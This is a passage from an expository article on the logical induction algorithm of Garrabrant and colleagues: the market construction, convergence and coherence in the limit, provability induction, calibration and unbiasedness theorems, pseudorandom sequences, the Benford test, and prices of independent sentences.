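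If the formula involves k sentences, the possible price lists form a k-dimensional cube, and the revision maps this cube continuously into itself. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, the revision leaves at least one price list unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys a sentence only if it costs $1 and sells one only if it costs nothing, so it cannot profit in any world. For example, a trader that buys 0.6 − 2p shares at price p would buy 0.4 shares at 10 cents and sell 0.4 at 50 cents. Its fixed point is 30 cents, where it does nothing. If a trader buys one share whatever the price, the fixed point is $1.

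The exact fixed point may contain irrational numbers, so MarketMaker searches through lists of fractions until it finds one at which the trade on day n gains at most 2^−n dollars in every world. For each list, it has to check only 2^k combinations of truth values. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never exceeds 1, the trader can gain at most $1 over all days together and does not exploit the market.

That handles one trader, but the algorithm has to handle every efficient trader at once, and some of them take unlimited risks. Budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars and keeps the trader's losses within b in every plausible world. If a trade could push the losses past b, Budgeter shrinks the trade. Once the original trader would have lost b or more in some plausible world, Budgeter stops the trader for good. The trader who buys "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents a day could have lost $2 by the end of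 day 4, so a $2 budget stops it there. A $5 budget never affects it, because the sentence is proved after the trader has risked only $4.50.

Theorems influence the prices through Budgeter and the traders' own computations, but MarketMaker does not use them. A new theorem rules out some worlds, which cannot lower the worst-case value of a trader's existing holdings. Traders that bet on the theorem therefore have more money for further trades, while traders that bet against it do not recover what they staked.

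TradingFirm combines all the efficient traders into one. No program can determine in general whether another program always runs in polynomial time, so TradingFirm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. It runs each program for as many steps as its polynomial allows, and that trader makes no trade if the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then. The kth trader on the list joins on day k, in separate copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. TradingFirm multiplies the trades of the copy with budget b by 2^−(k+b) and adds the results. It can compute this sum over infinitely many budgets because, on any given day, all sufficiently large budgets leave a trader's trades unchanged, so it can add their weights in one step.

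The algorithm then repeats two steps every day:

1. TradingFirm uses the earlier prices and the theorems so far to write a combined formula for the day.
2. MarketMaker finds prices at which this formula gains at most 2^−n dollars in every world. These are the day's probabilities.

This avoids circularity because TradingFirm's formula contains today's prices as unknowns, and MarketMaker solves for them. A sentence that does not occur in the formula gets a price of 0, so on the first day almost every sentence has probability 0, and so does its negation. Any trader can profit by buying both, so the prices must eventually rise.

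No efficient trader can exploit these prices:

1. Suppose one did. It is somewhere on TradingFirm's list, say at place k. Its losses have a limit, so some budget b never restricts it.
2. TradingFirm would receive a fraction 2^−(k+b) of that trader's unlimited gains. All the other copies together can cost it at most $2, since each loses no more than its budget and the weights shrink much faster than the budgets grow. TradingFirm's own gains would then have no upper limit.
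3. But MarketMaker sets the prices against TradingFirm itself, which can therefore gain at most $1 in total. This is a contradiction.

A reader's comment under Yuan's post calls TradingFirm a "super-bookie". TradingFirm is too slow to count as an efficient trader, but it is computable, which is all MarketMaker requires.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) likens the method to online learning, in which a program gives more weight to advisers that have done well so far. Unlike these advisers, a trader need not predict anything. If φ and "not φ" together cost 70 cents, a trader can buy both and make 30 cents without knowing what φ means. Each trader can correct one kind of mistake in the combined prices and ignore everything else.

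### Convergence and coherence in the limit

Garrabrant and colleagues collect seventeen properties that people have wanted from reasoning about logic. They designed the algorithm for only two of them, computability and safety from efficient traders, and they prove that ten more follow. This is good evidence that the criterion is natural, though they admit that some of the ten hold only in the limit, or with errors that may shrink slowly. They prove these properties by supposing that the prices lack one and then describing an efficient trader that would get rich as a result.

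For example, the price of every sentence converges. If the price of φ fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. To keep its trades continuous, it starts buying when the price drops below 45 cents and owns a full share by the time the price reaches 40. It starts selling above 55 cents and has sold everything by 60. Each round trip earns at least 10 cents. The trader never holds more than one share, so its net loss never exceeds 45 cents. Without that cap, it might buy 10 shares in one round, 100 in the next and 1,000 in the third, and its possible losses would have no limit even though every round made money.

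This argument does not depend on whether φ is true or provable, so the prices of independent sentences also converge.

The limiting prices, written P_∞, are also coherent. Suppose Γ proves φ but the price of φ settles at 90 cents. Once the proof is out and the price has settled, a trader can buy a share every day and gain about 10 cents each time. If Γ refutes φ and the price stays above 0, a trader can profit in the same way by selling shares. Now suppose Γ proves that φ and ψ are not both true, and the prices settle at 30 cents for φ, 40 cents for ψ and 60 cents for "φ or ψ". A trader can sell one share each of φ and ψ for a total of 70 cents and buy a share of "φ or ψ" for 60. If one of the sentences is true, the trader receives $1 and owes $1. If neither is true, the trader receives and owes nothing. The trader therefore keeps the 10 cents in every plausible world and can repeat the trade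 the next day.

These traders have to start after the prices have settled and the relevant theorem has appeared. Nobody needs to know which day that is, because for every possible starting day there is a trader with that day written into its program, and none of them can exploit a logical inductor. The proof therefore shows that the prices become coherent but gives no indication of when.

By Gaifman's theorem, P_∞ is a weighted mixture of completions of Γ. Demski's earlier algorithm also becomes coherent in the limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues do not regard this as the main advantage of their own algorithm. Giving theorems a high probability before their proofs are available is harder than achieving coherence in the limit.

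### Believing theorems before their proofs arrive

Provability induction is the basic result of this kind. If φ_1, φ_2, … is an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, then P_n(φ_n) tends to 1 if they are all theorems and to 0 if they are all refutable. Inductive coherence already required this, but here it follows from the criterion about traders.

Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but Γ cannot prove that it does so on every input. For each n, the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is still a theorem, because running the program would verify it. Running it might take far more than n days, but writing the sentence down is quick. Provability induction implies that from some point on, a logical inductor gives the nth sentence a probability near 1 by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa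 Ramanujan, who often produced formulas without proofs. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably believe the next one before proving it.

The proof again uses a trader with limited risk. Suppose P_n(φ_n) were below 90 cents infinitely often:

1. The trader waits for a day n when φ_n costs less than 90 cents and buys one share.
2. It buys nothing more until the deductive process has proved φ_n. The share is then worth $1 in every plausible world, and the trader has gained at least 10 cents.
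3. It goes back to the first step.

The trader never holds more than one unproven share, so it never risks more than $1, and its gains have no upper limit. A version of this trader that changes its trades continuously, holding fractions of shares if necessary, exploits the market. It also has to detect proofs without searching for too long, so on day n it uses at most n steps to check each earlier day's theorems. It may detect a proof late, but it always does so eventually.

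This trader can be extremely slow to exploit a mispricing. Suppose the proof of φ_n appears on day 10^(n−1), and the market underprices every sentence in the sequence. The trader buys φ_1 and collects on day 1, then buys φ_2 on day 2 and collects on day 10. Next it buys φ_10, whose proof arrives on day one billion. Until then, the market could underprice every new theorem in the sequence without losing more money to this trader. Garrabrant and colleagues say they chose these traders to make the proofs easy, and that cleverer ones would exploit the market faster.

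A market assigns probabilities p_n to sentences φ_n "in a timely manner" if P_n(φ_n) − p_n tends to 0 as the day n increases. Both the sentences and the probabilities p_n must be efficiently computable. If the rows of the spreadsheet follow the order of the sequence, this is a condition on the diagonal entries, P_n(φ_n).

"Timely" means that the market reaches the right probability for φ_n by about the time a program could have written φ_n down, however long the proof takes. This holds only for n > N, and the definition sets no limit on N. Like inductive coherence, the definition allows any errors in the first trillion entries, so it guarantees nothing about a single sentence considered by itself.

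Matching the nth sentence with the nth day is somewhat arbitrary, and other pairings would make little difference. If φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … is an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, so are φ_2, φ_4, φ_6, … and φ_1, φ_4, φ_9, …. Provability induction applies to these sequences too, so once n is large enough, a logical inductor gives a high probability by day n to φ_2n and to the sentence numbered n².

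Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that if the limiting prices P_∞(φ_n) approach an efficiently computable pattern p_n, then for large n the price of φ_n is close to p_n on day n and every later day. They call this persistence of knowledge. By their theorem on preemptive learning, if the price of each φ_n reaches p on day n or later, then for large n it is already at least about p on day n. Provability induction is the case p = 1, because every theorem's price eventually approaches 1.

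These results do not yet justify assigning 10% to a claim about a distant digit of π. Garrabrant and colleagues consider the digits at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that computing the digits soon becomes infeasible. The sentences "this digit is a 7" are easy to write down, and each is decidable, so each one's price converges to 0 or 1. But as far as anyone knows, no efficient program can predict which sentences are true, so provability induction does not apply. Preemptive learning would imply a price of about 10% for the nth sentence on day n if that price were certain to spend some time at 10% before the digit was computed. The theorems about calibration and apparently random sequences are needed to show that these day-n prices do settle near 10%.

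### Running time and the choice of what to think about

Garrabrant and colleagues say the algorithm is not practical and call its running time "abysmal". They don't give an exact figure, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the fractions. With 20 sentences and prices in whole cents, a brute-force search in MarketMaker alone would face about 10^40 possible price lists, and checking a single list can mean going through about a million combinations of truth values. Such a search is infeasible even when TradingFirm has only a few traders.

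Garrabrant and colleagues compare the algorithm to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which no computer can carry out exactly but which has much in common with practical methods that combine many predictors. The criterion can also be defined with time limits other than polynomial time. Allowing only traders that run in linear time, for example, would give a faster market that detects fewer patterns. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues suggested trying this in a narrow field, with a small collection of simple traders and approximate prices, but whether it would work well was still an open empirical question.

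The other concession is that the algorithm cannot direct its computation toward a particular question, which matters more to someone with a specific conjecture in mind. It has no way to look for sentences that might imply or refute Goldbach's conjecture, as a person curious about it would. It takes whatever theorems the deductive process releases and runs every trader on its list, whether or not they have anything to do with Goldbach. Garrabrant and colleagues speculate that a separate program could decide where to spend computing time and consult a logical inductor about which facts are likely to be related, but they do not develop the idea.

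In the discussion under Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield objected that this leaves out one of the most interesting parts of the subject, which is what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture. His example, inspired by the mathematician George Pólya, is a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off. Suppose you have derived a formula and are 50% sure it is correct. A friend points out that when the height is zero, it gives the correct area for a flat ring. If you thought there was a 10% chance that the formula was wrong but would still pass this test, you should now be 0.5/0.6, or about 83%, sure that it is correct.

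That calculation gives a reason for the new figure that another person could check or dispute. A logical inductor provides no such reason when its price changes, because the change comes from a shift in the balance of a huge number of weighted trades. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge in their 2017 paper that the way their algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent".

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the algorithm's inventors, answered Corfield's related point that mathematicians rely heavily on analogies. Suppose an efficient program can write down two lists of hard sentences about different kinds of mathematical object, and the nth sentences of the two lists are usually both true or both false. A logical inductor will eventually give the two nth sentences nearly the same probability, except where it has found a better way to predict whether they are true. Benson-Tilsen added that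 if mathematicians make their creative leaps by a method that a polynomial-time program could carry out, a trader could use that method too, and the prices would become at least as accurate as the mathematicians' predictions.

The mathematician Mike Shulman found this interesting but doubted that many real analogies consist of two lists that match sentence by sentence. His doubt seems justified. A mathematician who believes a conjecture because it resembles a known theorem often has only that one pair, and no list from which a trader could make repeated profits.

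## Calibration theorems for sentences that are eventually decided

Provability induction covers sequences in which every sentence is a theorem. Most lists of hard questions mix true sentences with false ones, and a reasoner who can't yet tell them apart needs probabilities in between. Garrabrant and colleagues prove several theorems about a logical inductor's probabilities on such lists. The theorems compare the price of the nth sentence on day n with the answer that Γ eventually gives, and they share two assumptions:

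1. The sequence φ_1, φ_2, … is efficiently computable.
2. Every sentence in it is decidable. Write t_n = 1 if Γ proves φ_n, and t_n = 0 if Γ refutes it.

### Calibration and bias in the long run

The theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call Recurring Calibration concerns the days on which the price falls in some range, such as 79% to 81%. Simply counting those days would make the count jump whenever a price crossed 79%, and traders cannot use rules that jump. So each day gets a weight w_n from 0 to 1 that changes gradually near the ends of the range. With a margin of half a percentage point, the weight is 0 at 79%, rises to 1 at 79.5%, stays there up to 80.5% and is back to 0 at 81%. The margin may vary from day to day, as long as a fast program can compute it. If the weights add up to infinity, then the weighted frequency of truth,

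(w_1t_1 + … + w_nt_n) / (w_1 + … + w_n),

has a limit point from 79% to 81%. In other words, there is a number in that range to which the frequency keeps returning, as closely as one likes, infinitely often. If the frequency converges, its limit lies in the range.

The weights must sum to infinity because the theorem cannot constrain a range that the market uses on only finitely many days. If the market assigns 80% to a sentence on each of a thousand days and never again, all thousand sentences could be false.

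Calibration alone still allows errors to cancel. Suppose that each odd-numbered sentence says that a particular distant digit of π is 7, and 10% of these sentences are true. Each even-numbered sentence says that a particular distant digit is even, and 50% of these are true. A forecaster who assigns 30% to every sentence is perfectly calibrated, but is 20 points too high on the claims about 7s and 20 points too low on the others.

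Recurring Unbiasedness rules this out for a logical inductor. The theorem applies to every weighting that meets two conditions:

1. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to infinity. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a weighting divergent.
2. The weighting is generable from the prices. This means that a polynomial-time program can write down, for each n, a formula that turns the prices up to day n into the weight w_n. The formulas are the same continuous ones that traders use.

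The weight can therefore depend on n, on anything a fast program can work out about φ_n, and on what the market has been charging. For every such weighting, the average error

B_n = (w_1(P_1(φ_1) − t_1) + … + w_n(P_n(φ_n) − t_n)) / (w_1 + … + w_n)

has 0 as a limit point, and if it converges, it converges to 0. Recurring Calibration is the special case in which the weights track a price range. A weighting of 1 on odd days and 0 on even days exposes the forecaster who says 30% to everything.

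This supplies the rule a calibration standard needs for choosing which parts of a record to check separately. The rule includes every part that an efficient method can pick out and whose total weight is infinite. A forecaster with an infinite record could no longer hide bad rain forecasts among sunrise forecasts, because a fast program can tell the two apart.

### How a trader profits from a lasting bias

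The proof uses traders who would get rich if the average error stayed on one side of zero. For example, suppose for simplicity that every weight is 1, and that B_n stays below −10 percentage points from day 50 on. The market has then priced the sentences more than 10 cents too low on average.

1. A trader starts on day 99. It buys 0.0005 shares of each day's sentence until it has bought one share in total, which takes it to day 2,098.
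2. Someone who had bought a full share every day from day 1 to day 2,098 would be more than $209.80 ahead once all the sentences were decided. The first 98 days can account for at most $98 of this, so the days on which the trader was active account for more than $111.80. The trader bought 0.0005 of each share, so it gains more than 5 cents.
3. Other traders start on day 100, day 101 and so on. The later a trader starts, the smaller its daily stake, because it has to allow for more missed days. Each still gains at least 5 cents on one share's worth of purchases.
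4. A single efficient trader imitates all of these. It scales down each new run of purchases so that its unfinished runs never involve more than one share altogether. When enough of the sentences in a run have been decided, the profit on that run is certain, and the trader can use the freed budget for later runs.

The combined trader risks at most $1 and its gains have no upper limit, so it would exploit the market. No such trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the inductor's average error cannot stay below −10 points forever, or below any other negative number. The same argument with a trader who sells instead of buying shows that the average error cannot stay above any positive number forever. As the weights add up, each new forecast moves the average less, so eventually it cannot cross zero without coming close to it. The average error must therefore come close to zero infinitely often.

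The proof uses decidability in steps 2 and 4. The profit in step 2 depends on each share eventually paying exactly t_n, which happens only if Γ proves or refutes the sentence. Step 4 depends on the trader recovering its budget. If the runs included independent sentences, then on every later day some plausible worlds would make them true and others false. The profit might then never become certain, and the trader's one-share budget could stay committed permanently.

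Some miscalibration can be detected without knowing which statements are true. If a predictor gives 60% to each of a hundred statements and 60% to each of their negations, exactly half of the two hundred are true, so the predictor is miscalibrated whichever half that is. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) develops this idea into a test and applies it to four real predictors. Every confirmatory test found miscalibration. However, tests of this kind cannot show that a predictor is calibrated, because probabilities can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. Detecting consistent errors requires knowing which statements are true.

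### Clusters of sentences that share one answer

Garrabrant and colleagues use a sequence of sentences to show why Recurring Unbiasedness guarantees only a limit point. The sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in the kth cluster states that the digit of π at position Ack(k, k) is even, where Ack is the fast-growing Ackermann function. A reasoner who can't predict these digits should give every sentence a probability of 50%.

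Suppose a forecaster does so, and only the fourth cluster turns out to be true. After four clusters, 1,000 of the 1,111 sentences are true, or about 90%, so the 50% forecasts look 40 points too low. The fifth cluster then adds 10,000 false sentences. The frequency falls to 1,000 out of 11,111, or about 9%, and the same forecasts look 41 points too high.

Between these two points, after the 2,000th sentence, exactly half of the sentences so far are true, so the average error of the 50% forecasts is zero. This happens again whenever a true cluster follows a false one or the reverse, because each cluster is about nine times as large as all the earlier ones together. The frequency of true sentences ends up above 90% after a true cluster and below 10% after a false one. If the digits keep switching between even and odd, this frequency never converges. The average error then passes through zero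 infinitely often without converging to it, which is enough to satisfy Recurring Unbiasedness.

A trader cannot profit from these swings without predicting the digits. After the fourth cluster, it might conclude that the market underprices the sentences by 40 cents, buy shares in the fifth cluster, and lose its whole stake. The traders in the proof are sure to profit only if the underpricing lasts until they finish buying, however long that takes.

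Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, study the same difficulty with real randomness. In their model, forecasters predict the first toss of a fair coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times, and so on, and they make all their predictions about a toss before learning the result. The best forecast is always 50%, which has a squared error of 0.25. A gambler who is always 100% sure of heads has an expected squared error of 0.5, but just after a coin lands heads, the gambler's average error is at most about 0.1, which looks better than the best forecast. A gambler who is always sure of tails looks better after each tails. No forecaster can match both gamblers on average error, because that would require guessing the tosses correctly.

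One remedy is to give later forecasts less weight. If the nth forecast has weight 1/n, every large cluster gets a total weight of about 2.3, and the weighted frequency of truth settles at 50% if half of the clusters are true. But Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor point out that this works only if clusters grow at about this rate. If the kth cluster had 10^(10^k) sentences, the latest cluster would again dominate the record. Choosing new weights for each sequence would require knowing in advance which sentences are true or false together.

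Another remedy is to check conditional probabilities. A reasoner who has learned that the first sentence of a cluster is true should be nearly certain of the second. Garrabrant and colleagues reject this approach because people usually want the unconditional probability of a single sentence, such as a claim about a particular program's output. To recover it from conditional probabilities, one would have to combine all 2^(n−1) possible outcomes for the n−1 earlier sentences, and the many small errors could add up to a useless answer.

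### Forecasts with feedback

What does work is to score a forecast only if there has been time to find out how the previous scored forecast turned out. Garrabrant and colleagues describe such a schedule with a deferral function. This is a function f such that f(n) is larger than n and a program can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). Their theorem on Unbiasedness From Feedback adds two conditions to those of Recurring Unbiasedness:

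1. For some strictly increasing deferral function f, the weights are zero except on days f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on.
2. A program can work out whether the sentence for day f(n) is true in a number of steps at most proportional to f(n + 1).

The average error B_n then converges to 0. It no longer just visits zero now and then.

In the clusters example, suppose the schedule includes day 112, the first day of the fourth cluster. The next scored forecast must come after a program could have computed the digit at position Ack(4, 4). In the usual version of Ack, this number is too large to write out, so the schedule skips the fifth cluster and a vast number of later ones. Each digit then counts at most once, and a single cluster can no longer greatly change the record.

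Every efficiently computable sequence of decidable sentences has such a schedule. One can set f(n + 1) to the number of steps it takes to search for a proof or refutation of the sentence for day f(n), or to f(n) + 1 if that is larger. Each search ends because every sentence is decidable. But the scored forecasts may be extremely rare, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the forecasts in between.

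The trader in this proof works differently from the earlier ones. It imagines starting with $1. If the market tends to underprice the scored sentences, the trader proceeds as follows:

1. On day f(n), it buys shares of that day's sentence in proportion to its current wealth and the day's weight. With a weight of 1, it might buy 0.03 shares for every dollar it has.
2. It sells them on day f(n + 1). By then a fast program can know the answer, so provability induction implies that the price is close to $1 if the sentence is true and close to 0 if it is false, except perhaps on some early days.
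3. It uses its new wealth to decide how much to buy next.

The trader always stakes only a small part of its wealth, so it can never lose more than the imaginary dollar. Its gains multiply instead of adding up. If it buys ε shares per dollar and W is the total weight so far, Garrabrant and colleagues show that the natural logarithm of its wealth is at least

εW(−B_n − 2ε) − C,

where the constant C covers the early days. Suppose ε is 0.03, the sentences have been 10 points too cheap on average, and W has reached 10,000. Then εW(−B_n − 2ε) is 12, which multiplies the trader's wealth by about 160,000, apart from the fixed factor that C contributes.

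Feedback restores convergence because the trader has at most one bet outstanding at any moment, so its wealth reflects the market's record up to that moment. If the average error drops below −3ε infinitely often, even without staying there, the logarithm of the trader's wealth is at least ε²W − C each time, which grows without bound. In the clusters example, by contrast, a trader that buys every sentence has to place 10,000 bets on the same digit before any of them is settled.

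Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, uses a different sort of reasoner to obtain convergence for every sequence. Kusum's predictor forecasts a sequence of zeros and ones and sees each digit before it forecasts the next. With feedback this fast, it would have to guess only on the first sentence in each cluster. The predictor also has access to a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about what randomized programs will probably output, including programs that consult the oracle itself. The oracle answers at random where a definite answer would create a paradox.

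The proof compares the predictor with rival predictors that adjust its forecasts. If the forecasts had a lasting bias on some weighted part of the sequence, a rival could make a small correction there and accumulate an unlimited advantage. But the predictor's design limits each rival's advantage to an amount that depends on the length of the rival's description. The result does not carry over to a logical inductor, which is an ordinary program and may have to wait an enormous time for each answer.

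### Sequences that look random

The unbiasedness theorems limit average errors. To show that the price of each late sentence in a sequence is close to 10%, Garrabrant and colleagues need the stronger assumption that no efficient method can find a pattern in the sequence. They call a sequence of decidable sentences pseudorandom with frequency p, relative to a set of divergent weightings, if the weighted frequency of truth converges to p for every weighting in the set. Their theorem on Learning Pseudorandom Frequencies has these hypotheses:

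1. The sequence is efficiently computable.
2. Its sentences are decidable.
3. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p relative to all divergent weightings that are generable from the market's prices.

Then P_n(φ_n) tends to p as n increases. Provability induction is the case p = 1, because every weighting of a sequence of theorems gives a truth frequency of 1.

Suppose the sentences "the digit of π at position Ack(n, n) is a 7" are pseudorandom with frequency 10%. If the market priced them below 8 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy shares each time. Its purchases are a weighting generable from the prices, so pseudorandomness implies that about 10% of the shares it buys will pay $1. The trader therefore receives about 10 cents a share on average, after paying at most 8.

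Like the trader in the proof of provability induction, this one never holds more than one share in undecided sentences. Because every sentence is eventually decided, the trader always gets its budget back, and its total purchases are infinite. If some sentences were never decided, the total might be finite, and pseudorandomness would then imply nothing about how many of the purchases pay off.

This theorem yields the 10% probability that people give to a distant digit of π having a particular value, but only for the nth sentence on day n. It also requires the digits at these positions to be hard to predict, which nobody has proved.

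Whether a sequence is pseudorandom depends on how much computing the reasoner can do. For the simpler sentences "the nth digit of π is a 7", a program can compute the digit in time polynomial in n, so an efficient weighting can give weight 1 exactly when the digit is a 7. All the sentences with weight 1 are then true, so the sequence is not pseudorandom to a logical inductor. For large enough n, a logical inductor gives the correct digit a probability near 1 by day n. No known program can compute the digits at the Ackermann positions in the available time. Neither sequence would look random to a reasoner with unlimited time.

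If someone tossed a coin with probability p of heads to settle each sentence, the sequence would be pseudorandom with probability 1. Garrabrant and colleagues note that this falls outside their setting, because a program must be able to list the axioms of Γ. For deterministic sequences, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor wrote in 2016 that they knew of no satisfactory definition of randomness for a reasoner with limited computing time. The definition in terms of weightings is enough for the theorem, but it makes the assumption depend on the market, because the weightings may use the market's prices.

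The theorem does not cover the clusters, because the frequency of truth there does not converge when every sentence has weight 1. It also does not cover the sequence that alternates between claims about 7s and claims about even digits, which has no single frequency p. A more general theorem, Learning Varied Pseudorandom Frequencies, covers both. It replaces p with a sequence of probabilities p_n, generable from the prices, and requires only that, for some deferral function f, the weighted average of p_n − t_n tends to 0 for f-patient weightings. A weighting is f-patient if the total weight it puts on the days from n to f(n) stays within a fixed limit for every n.

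The conclusion is that P_n(φ_n) − p_n tends to 0. If the digits are unpredictable, prices for the alternating sequence are near 10% on odd days and near 50% on even days.

For the clusters, one chooses an f that grows fast enough for a program to compute the digit for day n by day f(n). A patient weighting then cannot give weight 1 to all 10,000 sentences in the fifth cluster, all 100,000 in the sixth and so on. It could give each sentence in the fifth cluster a weight of 1/10,000 if it then waited for the answer before putting much weight on later clusters. If the parities behave like fair coin tosses, the frequency of truth converges to 50% under all patient weightings, and the theorem implies that the market's prices for the clustered sentences approach 50%. This is the right forecast, even though the unweighted frequency of truth differs from it by about 40 percentage points at the end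 of each cluster.

### The Benford test

Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) had already turned the learning of such frequencies into a test in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*. They considered the first digits of a fast-growing sequence of numbers, written 3↑ⁿ3. The first number is 3^3 = 27, the second is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion, and the third is a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion threes. They thought it unlikely that anyone would ever know the third number's first digit.

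The numbers 3↑ⁿ3 are all powers of 3. The proportion of all powers of 3 that start with 1 is log10(2), or about 30.1%. This is an instance of Benford's law, which describes how often each first digit occurs in many collections of numbers. An algorithm passes the Benford test if its probability for "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1" tends to log10(2) as n increases. It must produce each probability within a time limit much too short to compute the digit.

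A program could pass by having 30.1% written into it. The generalized Benford test prevents this by requiring the right limit on every "irreducible pattern", a forerunner of a pseudorandom sequence. A set of decidable sentences is an irreducible pattern with probability p if no short, fast program can pick out a part of it with a noticeably different frequency of truth. More exactly, if a program of k bits picks out at least m sentences, the frequency among the first m of them must differ from p by less than

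c × k × √(log log m) / √m,

where c is a constant for the whole pattern. This is about as fast as the frequency of heads settles down in real coin tosses. For m = 10,000 and natural logarithms, it comes to about 1.5 percentage points times c times k. The 2016 definition of pseudorandomness requires the frequencies to converge but sets no such speed. That the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3 form an irreducible pattern is a conjecture, just like the unpredictability of π at the Ackermann positions.

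The 2015 algorithm passes the generalized test by searching for suitable collections of sentences to compare with the one being assessed. For the sentence numbered N, it tries the probabilities 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1, and examines pairs of short programs, X and Y, that each pick out a collection of sentences including this one. X picks out similar sentences, and Y is used to look for a part of that collection in which the proposed probability is wrong. The algorithm checks how often the sentences in both collections are true, counting only those it has time to decide. It chooses the probability that best meets the condition that, for every Y, there is some simple X for which this frequency stays close to the probability.

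If the standard axioms of set theory, Γ, prove ψ, this algorithm's probabilities for ψ, "not not ψ", "not not not not ψ" and so on tend to 1. If Γ refutes ψ, they tend to 0. If ψ is independent of Γ, it is not clear that they converge. The 2015 paper left open whether any algorithm could pass the generalized test and also converge to coherent probabilities. A logical inductor does both in a slightly different setting, where the reasoner revises its probability for each sentence every day.

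### When unbiased forecasts carry no information

A forecast can be unbiased and still not help tell true sentences from false ones. On the digits at Ackermann positions, a logical inductor's price on day n approaches 10% whether or not the digit is a 7, and its average squared error approaches 0.09. A reasoner who knew all the digits would give each sentence 0 or 100% and have a squared error of zero. That reasoner would also be unbiased under every weighting, so the unbiasedness theorems do not distinguish it from the logical inductor.

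A pattern that can be detected efficiently forces a logical inductor to give more informative forecasts. Suppose half of the sentences in a sequence are true, and a quick test divides the sequence into two equal parts, with 80% of the sentences true in the first part and 20% in the second. A forecast of 50% for every sentence is calibrated overall, but 30 points too low on the first part and 30 points too high on the second. A trader could run the test, buy in the first part and sell in the second. If the sentences have no further pattern that an efficient method can find, the market's prices must approach 80% in the first part and 20% in the second.

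Now suppose the test takes exponentially long and no faster test works. The test would still be informative, but no efficient trader could use it by day n. If no efficient method can distinguish the sequence from fair coin flips, the prices on day n approach 50%. The market is then unbiased because its traders can't find the pattern in time, but someone with a better method would be right to disagree with almost every price.

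Some sequences have neither a pattern that traders can use nor stable frequencies under patient weightings. Garrabrant and colleagues say that where the frequency of truth swings and no fast program can predict the swings, the prices "might be pure guesswork". Recurring Unbiasedness still applies, but errors that cancel over long stretches can satisfy it. Suppose a sequence has long blocks of mostly true sentences and long blocks of mostly false ones, with nothing to show which kind comes next. A price of 70% throughout one block and 30% throughout another may then have no basis in the sentences, even if the running average error keeps returning to zero.

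## What the theorems leave out: sentences never decided, and any given date

These calibration theorems assume that Γ eventually proves or refutes every sentence in the sequence, because a trader's correct bet pays out when the sentence is decided. An independent sentence is never decided, so there is no outcome to compare with its price. The theorems also describe prices only in the limit, and do not constrain them on any given date, such as day 1,000 or day one trillion.

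### Prices of independent sentences

The criterion does put some limits on the prices of independent sentences. The theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call Non-Dogmatism states that P_∞(φ) is below 1 unless Γ proves φ, and above 0 unless Γ refutes φ. To prove the second half, suppose that Γ does not refute φ but the price of φ tends to 0 anyway:

1. A trader buys one share when the price drops below 50 cents, another when it drops below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It never spends more than $1 in total, and the number of shares it owns grows without limit.
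2. Since Γ does not refute φ, there is a plausible world on every day in which φ is true and each share is worth $1. The trader's net worth in these worlds has no upper limit, so it exploits the market.

None of these shares has to pay out, because gains in any plausible world count.

The theorem on Occam Bounds sets a minimum distance between the limit and 0 or 1. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest input that makes a fixed universal computer print φ. Then P_∞(φ) is at least C × 2^−κ(φ) unless Γ refutes φ, and at most 1 − C × 2^−κ(φ) unless Γ proves it, where C is a positive constant independent of φ. If κ(φ) is 100, then 2^−κ(φ) is about 8 × 10^−31. The bounds therefore exclude little besides 0 and 1, and they give no reason to prefer 70% to 20%.

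Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a result about any infinite list of sentences that a program can produce and that is consistent with Γ. A logical inductor's limiting prices for the conjunctions of the first n sentences, for every n, all stay above a single positive number. By contrast, a reasoner who gave each axiom of ZFC, the standard theory of sets, an independent 50% chance would give the first hundred together 2^−100 and the whole infinite list 0. This matters when someone adopts new axioms, because a conditional probability P(φ and ψ)/P(ψ) is undefined if P(ψ) is 0. The prices conditional on ψ, with a convention for days when P(ψ) is 0, are themselves a logical inductor for Γ plus ψ.

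Non-Dogmatism also means that the probability of a true Π1 sentence that Γ cannot prove does not converge to 1. For example, take a logical inductor over PA and any computable function f, however fast it grows. For large n, the inductor assigns a probability near 1 by day n to the sentence "no proof of a contradiction from PA has f(n) or fewer symbols". But its probability for "PA is consistent" converges to a value below 1, so the limiting probabilities violate the Gaifman condition.

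People often become more confident in the Collatz conjecture, a claim about repeating a simple calculation on any whole number, as computers check more starting numbers. The forum question *How much is known about the “inference rules” of logical induction?* asks whether a logical inductor's probability for such a general claim goes to 1 as it updates on more checked cases. It does not if Γ cannot prove the claim. Conditioning on a growing list of sentences produces a logical inductor for Γ plus the list. But Γ already proves every checked case, so the list adds nothing to what Γ can prove, and Non-Dogmatism keeps the limit below 1.

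Sawin and Demski proved that a computable reasoner must disbelieve some true Π2 sentences if it becomes certain of every true Π1 sentence. A logical inductor's caution exempts it from this theorem, because it does not become certain of every true Π1 sentence.

### Can a limiting price be wrong?

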